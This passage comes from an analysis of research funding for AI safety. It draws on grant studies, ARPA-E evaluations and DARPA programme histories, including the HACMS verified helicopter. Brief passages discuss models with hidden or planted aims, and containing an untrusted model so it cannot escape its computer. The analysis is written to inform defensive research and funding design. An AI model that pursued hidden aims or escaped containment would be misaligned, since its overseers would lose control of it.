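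Howell and colleagues' explanation is that companies knew of useful technologies that officials had not heard of. The same is probably true of AI safety, where officials know less than researchers about which methods are promising. But the Air Force, unlike most safety funders, could buy the technologies it liked. Patents and venture capital also indicate commercial promise, which is a poor guide to which safety methods most need public money. An open call for anything that makes AI safer might therefore attract many ordinary products. A call that names a neglected problem, such as finding hidden aims in models, and lets applicants choose the method would avoid some of this.

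### What $4 million would mean for AI safety

Taken at face value, Myers's estimate suggests that safety grants are far too small to redirect anyone:

| Grant | Size | $4 million is |
|---|---|---|
| NSF safety call of 2023, three years | Up to $800,000 | 5 times as much |
| NSF safety call of 2023, four years | Up to $1.5 million | 2.7 times as much |
| Britain's Alignment Project, first round | Up to £1 million (about $1.3 million) | About 3 times as much |
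| NIH grants in Myers's data | $1.9 million on average | 2.1 times as much |

The safety figures are maximums, so the average award falls even further short. At $4 million per scientist, the £15 million (about $20 million) that Britain announced for its Alignment Project would redirect five scientists.

This is almost certainly too pessimistic. The $4 million pays for staff and experiments rather than going to the scientist as a fee for switching. It is also the figure for a typical scientist, whereas an agency needs only the few who find the move easiest. The NIH's own calls offered $2–3 million in total, yet a typical application was one of about 25, of which nine won. But the scientists who move most easily were also the most likely to take up the topic without a grant.

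The figure may be too low in one respect. It is an expected amount, so an applicant with a 50% chance of winning would need the grant to be $8 million.

How easily scientists can change topic also depends on their field. A biologist may need new instruments, animals and permits, but a machine learning researcher who moves from making chatbots more helpful to making them harder to misuse can often keep the same models, code and chips. For machine learning researchers, the larger obstacles are probably limited access to the best models and the salaries companies offer, and Myers's data cover neither.

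Career stage may make an even bigger difference. Only about a fifth of the applicants to the NIH's targeted calls were new investigators. A doctoral student choosing a first topic has no laboratory to rebuild and little reputation to lose, so a grant that pays for students may redirect more research per dollar than one that tries to get their professor to change topics.

It is also unclear how much machine learning researchers have to change their topics to work on safety. Switching from image classifiers to attacks on language models might be a 10% change or a 50% one. Someone could estimate this by applying a similarity measure to the abstracts of machine learning papers. The NSF could go further by letting economists compare the later work of researchers it funded with that of researchers it turned down.

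### Researchers who moved without being paid to

The surge in conference papers after ChatGPT suggests that many machine learning researchers have taken up safety without a large targeted grant. If 500 research groups had each needed $4 million to do so, the total cost would have been $2 billion.

This is consistent with Myers, whose model includes reasons other than money for taking up a topic. ChatGPT brought safety closer to researchers' existing work, since anyone training language models could now study their failures with the same tools. In the model's terms, *S* rose for thousands of people at once, and *M* hardly had to change. In addition, some of the new authors were students who had never worked on anything else.

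Biomedical scientists have also changed fields for reasons other than money. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues, whose work Myers cites, found that after a leading researcher died, scientists from neighbouring fields moved into that researcher's field, apparently because it had become easier to enter. An agency might likewise make alignment easier to enter by paying for shared tools, good tests and access to models, which might attract more people than making individual grants larger.

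A funder could also cover the cost of switching fields directly. Myers knows of no grant meant simply to let a laboratory change its focus, since funders almost always expect results in return. Paying a professor's salary for a year while they learn a new field would cost far less than $4 million, though nobody has tested whether that would be enough.

A grant for a topic that has stayed small, such as AI control, is more likely to produce research that would not otherwise exist than a grant for interpretability, which is already popular. But few researchers have done similar work, so the cost of getting each one to switch may be nearer to Myers's estimate.

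## ARPA-E: comparing funded and rejected applicants

ARPA-E, the Department of Energy (DOE) agency modeled on DARPA, tries to fund research that companies and other agencies have passed over. Outside researchers have probably evaluated it more thoroughly than any other agency of its kind, and some of them compared companies it funded with companies it turned down. Its record is therefore a useful test of whether the ARPA model produces research that would not otherwise exist. By mid-2026, it had given $4.21 billion to more than 1,700 projects (DOE Office of Inspector General, 2026), or roughly $2.5 million per project.

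### Whether ARPA-E funds neglected work

ARPA-E calls neglected topics "white space", and its first awards to start-ups, in 2010, fit that description fairly well. Nine of the 25 companies worked on energy storage, compared with only 6% of all American clean-technology start-ups. Only one worked on solar cells, although a fifth of all such start-ups did. These figures come from *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E* (Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, 2020).

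*Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* (Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues, 2026) compared the publications of university scientists who had won Energy Department or NSF grants with those of similar scientists who had not. After the award, the winners' papers moved closer to the grant's topic than the other scientists' papers did. The effect was largest for ARPA-E, which recruits newcomers to clean energy, and smaller for general NSF calls.

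This is encouraging for anyone who wants to draw researchers into AI safety, and it agrees with what Myers found in biomedicine. But the comparison group was not made up of rejected applicants. A chemist who already planned to move into batteries is more likely to apply for a battery grant. Matching scientists on their past records does not account for such plans, so some of the movement might have happened without the money.

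### Papers and patents compared with other energy offices

Anna Goldstein, a consultant for the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), compared ARPA-E's awards with those of two other parts of the Energy Department: the Office of Science, which funds basic research, and the Office of Energy Efficiency and Renewable Energy (EERE), which funds more applied work.

| | ARPA-E | Office of Science | EERE |
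|---|---|---|---|
| Awards that led to at least one paper | 44% | 27% | 18% |
| Awards that led to at least one patent | 13% | 2% | 5% |
| Money awarded per patent | $8.2 million | $18.1 million | $28.4 million |

ARPA-E's lead over the Office of Science in papers came from its larger and slightly longer grants. Once Goldstein adjusted for these, the two published at the same rate. The lead in patents remained, and ARPA-E's awards had about three times the odds of EERE's of producing one. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so here they are 13/87 and 5/95.)

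Goldstein and Venkatesh Narayanamurti extended this work in 2018 to nearly 4,000 Energy Department awards. They found that the odds of producing both a paper and a patent were at least five times as high for ARPA-E awards as for similar awards elsewhere in the department. They concluded that discovery and invention often happen in the same project, and that an agency need not choose between them. Much alignment research also combines the two, since someone who builds a tool for inspecting a model may learn how the model works.

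These comparisons can't separate the effect of ARPA-E's methods from the effect of its purpose. An office that improves existing technology will probably produce fewer patents than one that looks for new technology, even if both are equally well run.

In 2017, a National Academies committee found "no signs that ARPA-E is failing". That is a weak standard, but the committee could hardly have applied a stricter one after six years, because a technology can take decades to show its value. Magnetic tape, for example, took more than 40 years to store more information per dollar than print, and its slow improvement seemed to have levelled off before then. Arati Prabhakar, then the director of DARPA, told the committee that there are "no viable metrics for judging success" in an agency of this type.

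### Start-ups that won and start-ups that lost

The 2020 study by Goldstein and colleagues came closer to measuring what an award adds. It covered 1,287 American clean-technology companies founded from 2005 to 2010, including the 25 that ARPA-E funded in 2010. The others were companies that ARPA-E had rejected that year, companies with EERE funding, and a large group that fit neither description.

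The rejected start-ups in the study had come fairly close to winning funding. They came from a list of 100 unsuccessful projects that ARPA-E had posted on its website as "encouraged applicants" to help them find other backers. The list covered only 18% of the applications ARPA-E had turned down.

In simplified form, the study predicted the number of patents a company would file from 2011 to 2014 as

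patents = exp(*a* + *bW* + *c* ln(1 + earlier patents) + *d* ln(1 + earlier venture capital) + other factors)

where *W* is 1 for a company with an ARPA-E award and 0 for the rest. The other factors were the company's age and its branch of clean technology. An estimate of 0.71 for *b* means that winners filed e^0.71, or about twice, as many patents as similar companies. Goldstein and colleagues used the same kind of model for the venture capital that companies raised through 2017. They then repeated both calculations on 238 companies matched by age, branch, and whether they already had patents or investors.

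The table converts their estimates into ratios, so a ratio of 2 means winners filed twice as many patents, or raised twice as much money, as the comparison group.

| Outcome | Sample | Winners against other clean-technology start-ups | Winners against rejected applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | All companies | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Patents | Matched companies | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| Venture capital | All companies | 1.1 | 4.3 |
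| Venture capital | Matched companies | 1.9 | 18 |

The best-known result, that winners filed twice as many patents, comes from comparing them with start-ups in general. Their lead over rejected applicants could be modest or large, depending on the sample. Because there were only 25 winners, the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

Winners had no clear lead over start-ups in general in raising venture capital, though the awards may still have had an effect. Winners raised an estimated 1.9 times as much as similar companies, but the margin of error ran from 0.7 to 5.1, so they might have raised 30% less or five times as much. Winners were also no more likely than start-ups in general to survive until 2019, be bought or go public, though they did better than rejected applicants on these measures.

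The ratio of 18 is too large to be the effect of a grant alone. *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014) found that an award from a different Energy Department programme, for small businesses, raised a company's chance of getting venture capital from 10% to 19%. Those figures are chances, while the ratio of 18 compares amounts, but a near doubling is a more believable effect than an eighteenfold rise.

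Part of the gap probably existed before the awards. Among the winners, 56% already had venture capital, compared with 18% of the rejected companies. The model adjusts for earlier funding, but it cannot adjust for a talented founder or a promising prototype that impressed both ARPA-E and investors. The rejected group may also have been unusually short of money, because a company with willing investors had little reason to let ARPA-E advertise it. The public rejection may also have deterred some investors.

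Physics Today's *ARPA–E can’t reach the promised land alone* (2020) describes other objections from former ARPA-E officials. David Danielson, one of the agency's first programme directors, found $230 million of venture capital that the study had missed. Adding that sum and the money raised by five spin-offs from ARPA-E projects would nearly double the winners' total of $984 million. One of the spin-offs was QuantumScape, a battery company from Stanford that was about to go public at an expected value of $3.3 billion.

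Goldstein replied that the study included only companies that already existed at the time of the award, so that it could compare similar companies. This is a good reason, since a company founded because of a grant has no counterpart among the rejected applicants. But the restriction excludes new companies formed to commercialize university research, which are the main way that research reaches the market. All 20 of the new companies that the 2017 assessment traced to ARPA-E awards had started in universities.

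### Why the 2026 assessment looks more favourable

A second National Academies committee reported in August 2026 that companies with ARPA-E awards later had more patents and follow-on funding than companies that applied unsuccessfully, according to the Academies' summary, *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation* (Lowry, 2026).

This finding is consistent with the 2020 study. The 2026 committee compared winners with unsuccessful applicants, and the 2020 study also found that winners raised more money than unsuccessful applicants did. The 2020 study found no clear advantage when it compared winners with start-ups that had not applied. Lowry does not say how large the new advantage is or how the committee adjusted for the winners' head start, so the summary adds support for the direction of the effect but not for any particular size.

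The Information Technology & Innovation Foundation (2017), a think tank, found that ARPA-E's companies raised more private capital than other clean-energy start-ups. The agency's choice of companies may explain some of that lead. In the 2020 data, 52% of winners and 40% of the start-ups that had not applied raised venture capital after 2010, but the difference was within the margin of error once the study adjusted for the companies' histories.

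The totals that accompany these studies are even weaker evidence of causation. Hiar's *Trump funding cuts threaten US energy innovation, National Academies warns* (2026) reports that ARPA-E projects have led to at least 173 companies, which have raised $15.2 billion from private investors. C3 Solutions' *ARPA-E* (2026), a white paper from an advocacy group, puts follow-on funding for all projects at nearly $20 billion, which went to 293 projects, or about one in six.

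Fervo Energy shows how little of such a total may be due to ARPA-E. The company drills deep wells to generate electricity from underground heat. In 2019 ARPA-E gave it $1.2 million to develop sensors that track how water flows through fractured rock. Fervo developed much of its drilling technology with private money, then went public in 2026. The sensors may have been essential, but crediting all of Fervo's later funding to ARPA-E means assuming that the company would have failed without the grant.

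### Discretion makes the effect harder to measure

ARPA-E's programme directors use their own judgement to choose projects. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) examines how they use it. Outside reviewers score each full proposal on potential impact, technical merit, the team's qualifications and the management plan. Goldstein and Kearney obtained the scores through 2015 and worked out which proposals would have won if the directors had followed the scores alone.

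ARPA-E would have rejected about half of the projects it funded if it had relied only on reviewers' scores. Directors tended to choose proposals that divided the reviewers, especially if at least one reviewer was enthusiastic, and proposals that reviewers described as "creative". The low-scoring projects did as well as the other funded projects on short-term measures.

This suggests that a good programme director can fund unusual ideas without an obvious loss of quality, which matters in a field like alignment, where experts disagree about basic questions. But nobody knows what the high-scoring proposals would have achieved with the same money, so the directors may not have done better than the reviewers. The directors were also technical specialists on three-year terms, so their record offers little support for giving similar discretion to political appointees, as President Trump's 2025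 order on grants does.

Howell estimated the effect of small-business grants by comparing companies just above and just below a funding cutoff, as did the study of Air Force awards. ARPA-E has no such cutoff because its directors don't choose solely by applicants' scores. If the directors choose well, the applicants they fund would have done better than those they reject even without the money, so comparing the two groups will overstate the effect of the funding.

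### Who carried out the evaluations

This evidence comes from fewer independent researchers than the number of studies suggests. Goldstein was the consultant for the 2017 assessment and co-wrote the 2018, 2020 and 2024 studies. Goldstein's work with Kearney began as part of that consulting, and Kearney invests with a firm that backs some ARPA-E companies, as Goldstein and Kearney disclose.

Congress required the 2026 assessment, and ARPA-E paid for it. The National Academies (2026) disclosed conflicts of interest for two committee members. One was a partner in an investment firm with stakes in clean-energy companies, some of which had ARPA-E money, and the other managed laboratory staff with current ARPA-E grants. The Academies judged that they could not find equally qualified people without such ties. Danielson, who criticised the 2020 study, also had ties to the agency, having worked there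 before joining an investment firm that had backed ten ARPA-E start-ups.

These ties warrant some caution, but Goldstein also published the result least favorable to ARPA-E, on venture capital. The study by Popp and colleagues is especially useful because it comes from a separate group and does not depend on patents or investors.

### New fields and failed projects

An agency that funds neglected work hopes that others will start working on it too. The 2026 committee looked for this by measuring "field crowding", or how closely later patents cluster around the technology an award funded. C3 Solutions reports that crowding rose significantly after about 40% of awards and did not change significantly after just over half.

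Field crowding is a better measure of the agency's purpose than the number of patents its winners file. But a director who is good at spotting fields that are about to grow would get the same result without causing any of the growth. Fusion may be an example. The American Nuclear Society's *ARPA-E commits $135 million for fusion commercialization* reports that four fusion companies, including Zap Energy and Type One Energy, came out of ARPA-E projects. The agency says its fusion projects have attracted more than $1.5 billion in private money. Investors also put billions into other fusion companies over the same years, so some of these projects might have found backers anyway.

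Battery prices have fallen below a target ARPA-E set, but that does not show that its funding caused the fall. In 2010 its BEEST programme gave ten teams $35 million to develop electric-car batteries that would cost no more than $250 per kilowatt-hour, when a typical lithium-ion system cost $800 to $1,200. By the 2017 assessment, 60% of BEEST projects had produced a patent, a far higher share than in most other programmes. Lithium-ion prices have since dropped well below $250. The news outlet Grist credits the drop to China's huge investment in manufacturing, so the industry could have met the target even if every BEEST project had failed.

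ARPA-E stopped some of its failing projects early. It cancelled two of the 14 projects in SWITCHES, a programme on new materials for power electronics, within two years. The 2017 committee was more worried that few large manufacturers took part, because this left nobody ready to produce the devices if the research succeeded.

Natron Energy failed much later. ARPA-E awarded the company $19.9 million in 2020 to bring its sodium-ion batteries closer to market. In 2024 Natron announced a $1.4 billion factory in North Carolina, but it could not find investors and shut down the following year. Grist links the closure to weaker interest in electric vehicles after President Trump's re-election. The 2026 committee wanted Congress to triple annual funding for the programme that had supported Natron, from about $40 million to $120 million, because few other funders support companies at this stage.

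There is little public evidence about ARPA-E projects that failed. The committee recommended that ARPA-E do more to measure and publish what it learns from projects that miss their milestones. In a young field, these lessons may be as useful as those from successful projects, because they keep other researchers from repeating approaches that failed.

### What could carry over to alignment

Patents are a doubtful measure even in energy. Norm Augustine, who chaired the committee that proposed ARPA-E, told Physics Today that some researchers file four or five patents where one would do, to impress their funders. Nelson (2021) found that the results federal agencies report often do not imply any public benefit, using ARPA-E as the main example. Alignment researchers seldom file patents, and venture capital goes to methods that sell.

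ARPA-E's record on patents and investment therefore offers little guidance on how much an alignment programme would achieve. Alignment also lacks a measure of progress equivalent to the price of a kilowatt-hour.

The evidence that ARPA-E changed what scientists work on is more relevant, because Popp and colleagues measured this change from the text of papers, and alignment researchers publish papers too. An agency could also adapt the measure of field crowding by counting papers from groups it did not fund. Even a modest rise would be easy to see on a topic as small as AI control. The agency would still need to compare it with a similar topic without funding, since interest in the whole field is growing.

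Fervo's grant suggests that building measurement tools is one kind of project worth funding. The company had a plausible method but could not see what was happening underground, and $1.2 million helped it build instruments to do so. Alignment researchers similarly struggle to detect unplanned aims that arise during training. A good test for these aims would help every group working on the problem and give programme managers a measure for setting milestones.

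An alignment agency could make itself easier to evaluate than ARPA-E without giving up its directors' discretion. Each director would fund the clearly strongest proposals, then list a few more good ones than the remaining budget could cover and draw lots among them. If ten programmes each had six such proposals and money for three, the agency would have 30 winners and 30 losers who differed only by chance. The losers' later papers would then be a fair guide to what the winners would have done without the money.

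## DARPA's record in fields without agreed methods

ARPA-E took its methods from DARPA, which has paid for research in unsettled fields since the early 1960s. Nobody appears to have compared DARPA's winners with the applicants it turned down, so the evidence comes from histories, interviews and the agency's own accounts. These sources describe one programme that helped to create computer science as a field, another that met its target and then lost its funding, and a third that spent $1 billion without reaching its goal. A more recent programme made a helicopter's software very hard to attack and is the closest precedent for public funding of AI safety.

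### Computing and AI laboratories in the 1960s

DARPA, known as ARPA until 1972, opened its computing office in 1962, when computer science barely existed as a university subject. Researchers disagreed about how to make a machine think, or whether anyone could. The office's first director, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, wanted people to be able to work with a computer directly, though he had no particular product in mind. At the time, most users handed in punched cards and waited for the results.

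Licklider's office backed a few universities, above all MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, and mostly let them decide what to do. It gave MIT about $2 million in 1963 to start a laboratory, Project MAC, and about $3 million a year after that. According to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), the office often approved proposals within weeks and funded at least three of its main centres through three-year contracts. Allen Newell, an AI pioneer at Carnegie Mellon, recalled that his group told ARPA about its plans only "in sort of general terms".

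The money helped produce time-sharing (which lets many people use one computer at once), interactive graphics and the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. It also helped train students. Those at the University of Utah, another of the centres, included John Warnock, who later co-founded Adobe, and Ed Catmull, who co-founded Pixar. AI research took much longer to produce useful results, but the office kept funding it.

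This freedom had drawbacks. Licklider worked with a former MIT colleague on the proposal for Project MAC, apparently reviewed it alone, and later went back to MIT to direct the project. Concentrating the money also gave a few laboratories great influence over which ideas others took seriously. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, a book on the limits of simple neural networks. Roland and Shiman cite Daniel Crevier, who wrote a history of AI and blames the book for almost stopping American research on neural networks. Slow computers also held back work on neural networks, which nearly all advanced AI now uses. An agency that funded only the leading alignment groups would similarly risk discouraging research that later proves important.

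DARPA became stricter about what it funded in the 1970s. Congress pressed the Defense Department to pay only for research with a military use, and George Heilmeier, DARPA's director from 1975 to 1977, asked how he would measure each programme's progress and success. Computer network researchers could answer easily, but many AI researchers could not. Basic research fell from about 60% of the computing office's spending to about 40%. According to Roland and Shiman, Heilmeier's questions forced some useful reforms. The questions also favoured fields that, unlike alignment, already had a measure of progress.

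### A speech system that met its target

DARPA did set a clear target for one part of AI in its Speech Understanding Research programme, which ran from 1971 to 1976 and cost about $15 million. Machines could already recognise single words from a familiar speaker, but researchers had almost no experience with connected speech, in which words run together. A study group therefore specified in advance that, within five years, a system should understand connected speech from many speakers, using a 1,000-word vocabulary and a restricted grammar, and get the meaning wrong less than 10% of the time.

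Harpy, a system from Carnegie Mellon, met the target. Its designers combined the grammar, the vocabulary and the pronunciation of each word into one large network. Harpy searched this network for the path that best matched the sound, dropping unpromising paths as it went. Dennis Klatt, a speech scientist at MIT, reviewed the programme in 1977 and reported that Harpy had a vocabulary of 1,011 words and misinterpreted about 5% of sentences. Two of the other systems in the final tests misinterpreted more than half.

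Harpy did well partly because its task was narrow. Users asked it to find abstracts of AI papers, and at each point in a sentence the grammar allowed an average of about 33 next words. The number of possible six-word sentences was therefore roughly

33⁶ ≈ 1.3 × 10⁹, compared with 1,011⁶ ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁸ without a grammar

so the grammar had excluded all but about one in a billion word sequences before anyone spoke. The target permitted this, but a pilot giving orders would not keep to such a grammar. Harpy was also too slow for conversation on the computers of the time.

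DARPA did not fund the follow-on programme that the researchers wanted. Roland and Shiman write that Heilmeier cut speech research because it had missed its benchmarks, but this is hard to reconcile with Klatt's figures. DARPA may have expected a system that soldiers could use, and Harpy was far from that. If so, the target omitted what DARPA cared about most. The same could happen to an alignment programme whose target is a score on a fixed set of planted aims.

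After the programme ended, Harpy's method of dropping weak paths, known as beam search, became standard in speech recognition. So did hidden Markov models, a statistical method that James Baker had applied to speech at Carnegie Mellon while the programme was running. An evaluator who considered only whether DARPA renewed the funding would have missed both results.

### Strategic Computing and the pressure of demonstrations

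In 1983 DARPA began a far more ambitious programme, Strategic Computing, which cost $1 billion over ten years. It aimed to build computers that could see, understand speech and reason. Chips were improving quickly, and researchers had built "expert systems", programs that apply rules taken from human specialists to a narrow problem. But nobody had a general method for vision or reasoning.

The programme's founders disagreed about how to proceed. Robert Kahn, who ran the computing office, wanted to fund chips, computers and AI software and see what became possible. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, needed something concrete to offer Congress and the armed forces, so he insisted on three applications with a timetable: a self-driving vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots, and battle-planning software for the Navy. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle,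 Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* explains that Clinton Kelly, the DARPA manager who helped outline them, relied on capabilities that he and others expected Kahn's research to produce. The timetable therefore depended on discoveries nobody had made yet.

In May 1985 the vehicle followed 1,016 metres of road in 1,060 seconds, or about 3.5 kilometres an hour, which DARPA called 100 times faster than any earlier autonomous vehicle. Six months later it passed another test, which required it to reach 10 kilometres an hour, take a sharp curve and turn itself around at a junction. But the engineers were finding vision much harder than they had expected. The system had trouble with shadows, dirt on the road and autumn sunlight glinting off pebbles in the surface. One road-finding program worked only on flat ground. Another could handle hills but not curves, and a program that handled both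 ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers.

Martin Marietta, the company building the vehicle, increasingly developed only what the next demonstration required. University researchers were supposed to test their own ideas on the vehicle, but the company's staff had little time to help them. In the two months before one demonstration, the staff ran more than 400 tests of their own. Chuck Thorpe of Carnegie Mellon feared that the programme's scientific goals would be "subverted in favor of engineering and demos".

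DARPA cancelled the vehicle and the pilot's assistant before they reached their goals. But the Navy got two useful planning systems, and the speech and language projects met or exceeded their 1983 goals. DART, a tool for planning military transport, was reportedly so valuable in the 1991 Gulf War that it justified everything the programme had spent on AI.

Roland and Shiman conclude that Strategic Computing produced some good components but failed to connect them into an intelligent machine. They blame unstable management as well as the difficulty of the science. Kahn, Cooper and Lynn Conway, who had drawn up the plan, all left in 1985, and managers tried at least eight schemes for running the programme. Short staff terms bring new ideas into DARPA, but they weaken a programme that needs ten years of consistent direction.

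Other judgements are kinder. John Alic, reviewing their book in *Computer technology* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2003), thought it would be misleading to call such a varied programme a failure. The National Academies' *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) credits the vehicle with the next major advance in driverless travel outdoors. Carnegie Mellon's researchers carried on with vehicles of their own. The science arrived 20 years after the first demonstration, when five driverless vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course in a 2005 race that DARPA organised.

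### Formal verification and the HACMS helicopter

From 2012 to 2017, DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) tried to protect vehicles from remote attack. It is a close precedent for AI safety because its researchers wanted strong evidence that a system would never do certain harmful things, even when an intelligent opponent tried to make it.

They used formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program does what its specification says. A specification is a precise statement of what the program is allowed to do. If *B* is the set of everything the program could ever do, and *S* is the set of behaviours that the specification allows, then the proof has to show that

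*B* ⊆ *S*, given assumptions *A*

where *A* covers matters such as whether the hardware works correctly. Ordinary testing cannot establish this. A program that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, and at a billion tests a second, checking them all would take about 10²² years. A proof covers every input at once, much as algebra proves a formula for all numbers, and a computer can check each step.

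Researchers had been proving programs correct since the 1960s, but for decades they could handle only small ones. In *The HACMS program*, Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) identify two later successes that persuaded DARPA to go ahead with HACMS: seL4, the verified core of an operating system, and CompCert, a verified compiler, which translates a programmer's code into machine instructions. seL4 came from a public research institute in Australia, and CompCert from one in France. HACMS therefore began with methods that worked, unlike DARPA's earlier programmes in AI.

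The aircraft team included Boeing, two other companies, the University of Minnesota and the Australian institute behind seL4. Its project cost $18 million over four and a half years, according to Computerworld's *Secure UAVs step closer following NICTA tests*. The researchers developed their methods on a small quadcopter, and Boeing applied them to the Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot.

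A Red Team of professional hackers first had six weeks to attack the original vehicles, with complete access to the source code. They took over the quadcopter in flight by making it ignore its operator's commands, crashing the operator's computer and then sending their own commands. They could also have crashed the helicopter or flown it wherever they liked.

The researchers then rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code, according to DARPA's *HACMS*, a retrospective on the agency's website. They proved that the new software was free of memory errors, a common way for attackers to get in. They also proved two properties about every message *m* that reached the quadcopter:

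- If *m* is malformed or lacks valid credentials, the quadcopter ignores it.
- If *m* is well formed and has valid credentials, the motor controller eventually acts on it.

The second property matters because a quadcopter that ignored every message would satisfy the first. The Red Team spent another six weeks on the new version and could not break in.

Rewriting all the software on a large helicopter was not practical, so the next phase tested whether verified and unverified software could share a computer. The engineers used seL4 to divide the helicopter's mission computer into sealed compartments and left the unverified camera software in one of them. They then gave the Red Team full control of that compartment. The attackers could wreck the camera software but could not break out of the compartment or affect the flight.

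In February 2017 the helicopter kept flying safely, with at least one pilot on board, while under attack from rogue camera software and a virus on a USB stick. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by seL4's developers, reports that Boeing's own engineers had done most of the rebuilding. That suggests companies can use verified components without hiring many proof specialists.

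The proofs and the attacks supported each other. A proof can rule out attacks that the Red Team might have missed, but it can depend on a false assumption, which an attacker may discover. In 2011, researchers testing compilers with random programs found bugs even in the formally verified compiler CompCert, though only in parts that the proof did not cover or relied on without verifying.

HACMS excluded radio jamming, physical tampering and faulty hardware. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) describes another type of attack that threatens drones protected only by the HACMS approach. DARPA, which paid for the work, says nobody has yet hacked the system, but that statement applies only to a limited set of attacks.

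The tools have been adopted, but slowly. DARPA has since used them on satellites and self-driving convoy trucks. Fisher, in *Formal Methods at Scale*, reports that Congress ordered the Defense Department to study these methods, and UNSW's *Trustworthy Systems* lists a secure communication device that several countries' armed forces use. Collins Aerospace (2025) reported that, under a later DARPA programme, it had completed its initial integration of seL4 with its software for autonomous missions. Its predecessor, Rockwell Collins, had worked on HACMS, so even a participant took about eight years to reach that stage.

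Fisher and colleagues hoped that military buyers would start to require proofs, and that companies would then use the same skills to make safer pacemakers and insulin pumps. Most of the published examples are still military. Verification was expensive and delayed products, an obstacle much like the alignment tax.

### Why alignment lacks this advantage

HACMS succeeded partly because its researchers could write down what they wanted. A message either has valid credentials or it doesn't. The equivalent for an AI model *f* would be

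*f*(*x*) ∈ *I*(*x*) for every situation *x*

where *I*(*x*) is the set of actions that its developers would approve of if they understood the consequences. Nobody knows how to define *I*(*x*) precisely. Developers could train a second model to judge which actions belong in it, but a proof would then show only that the first model satisfies the second.

Writing a specification can be hard even for ordinary software. The operating-system core seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code, and proving it correct took 11 person-years and 480,000 lines of proof. The compiler CompCert took three person-years in total. Fisher and colleagues suggest that this is partly because a compiler is easier to specify. It is correct if the translated program behaves like the original, but nobody can describe a correct operating-system core so briefly. AI systems that write proofs can reduce the labour, but people still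 have to decide what to prove.

Fisher and colleagues advise against verifying existing software, because it is much easier to write a program and its proof together. This also puts neural networks at a disadvantage. Their behaviour comes from training rather than from code that developers write line by line, so anyone who wants to verify one has to start with a finished system that nobody designed to be easy to prove things about.

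The idea of sealed compartments is easier to apply to AI. The engineers did not need to trust or even understand the camera software to stop it from interfering with the flight. AI control researchers want to contain an untrusted model in a similar way, and verified software could make it harder for a model to escape from the computer it runs on.

But a useful AI agent needs permission to write code, send messages or spend money, and it can do harm while staying within those permissions. The helicopter had a small version of this problem, because a hacked camera could still send false data to the mission software, which had to check what it received. Checking camera data is much easier than checking a research plan from a model with more expertise than its supervisors. British funders have since backed work on mathematical guarantees for AI, where writing the specification is a central difficulty.

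### Famous successes and forgotten failures

DARPA's best-known successes are a misleading sample of its work. Its website has a case study of HACMS, while Roland and Shiman note that its directors never mention Strategic Computing when they list the agency's achievements for Congress. DARPA commissioned their history of the programme but later withdrew its support. The official responsible thought a favourable history would look like a whitewash and DARPA's enemies would use a critical one against it. Roland and Shiman finished the book anyway, but few failed programmes have such a history.

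This is survivorship bias, which can make a common feature look like a cause of success. Suppose 15 of 100 DARPA programmes succeed, the rate Roland and Shiman suggest. A writer who studies only those 15 finds that 12 of them (80%) had a bold manager with wide discretion. But if 68 of the 85 failures (also 80%) had one too, having such a manager made no difference to the success rate, and the writer would have to look at the failures to find that out.

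Case studies also leave open what would have happened without the money. The ARPANET depended on packet switching, which breaks messages into small pieces and sends them separately. Donald Davies developed the idea independently in Britain, and Paul Baran worked on something similar at the RAND Corporation, so such networks would probably have appeared without Licklider's office, though perhaps later or in a less open form. Government planners can also overlook a technology that attracts heavy private investment. Kahn and his colleagues paid little attention to the personal computer when they planned Strategic Computing, yet private spending on personal computers soon far exceeded the programme's $1 billion.

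HACMS is less likely to have happened without DARPA. The seL4 kernel already existed, but it is hard to see who else would have paid Boeing to rebuild a military helicopter's software around it and then let hackers attack the helicopter in flight.

### What the field-building programmes had in common

| Programme | How long support lasted | Freedom to change direction | What others could reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
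| 1960s laboratories | More than a decade | Wide | Time-sharing, the ARPANET, trained students |
| Speech Understanding Research | Five years, then a gap | Wide on methods, little on the goal | Beam search and other methods |
| Strategic Computing | Ten years, with budget cuts and changes of plan | Little for the vehicle, more for basic research | Speech methods, a chip-making service |
| HACMS | Four and a half years, after long work on seL4 elsewhere | Little | Open-source software and proof tools |

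The 1960s laboratories, which had the longest support and the fewest fixed goals, did the most to build a field. Patience also mattered in the other cases. Speech recognition advanced when DARPA returned to it in the 1980s, and HACMS depended on years of earlier work at public institutes abroad. Three-year alignment grants are short by comparison, unless the funder expects to renew the successful ones.

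Shared tools are another common feature. The chip-making service MOSIS let university researchers have their own designs manufactured, which few could have afforded otherwise. In speech recognition, DARPA later had competing teams work from the same recordings, while a federal laboratory scored their systems on recordings the teams had not heard. Researchers could then tell which methods worked without first agreeing on a theory of speech. An agency could do the same for alignment by giving research groups access to the same models, with aims deliberately planted in them, and keeping some of those aims secret for the final test.

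In a 2010 study of DARPA's microelectronics office, based largely on interviews, Fuchs found that programme managers also introduced groups with related ideas to each other and gave new research directions enough credibility for companies and other funders to join in. Similarly, in 1972, before he joined the agency, Kahn organised a public demonstration of the ARPANET that persuaded many computer researchers to start using it.

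Both successful and failed projects used demonstrations and milestones. Kahn's demonstration came after the network was working, and the HACMS attack tests measured almost exactly what DARPA wanted to know. But the self-driving vehicle's milestones came before the science was ready and rewarded engineers for passing the next test. This supports reserving milestones for the measurable parts of alignment, such as containment, and giving the rest the long-term, loosely defined support that Licklider's office gave.

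## NSF grants for safe learning systems

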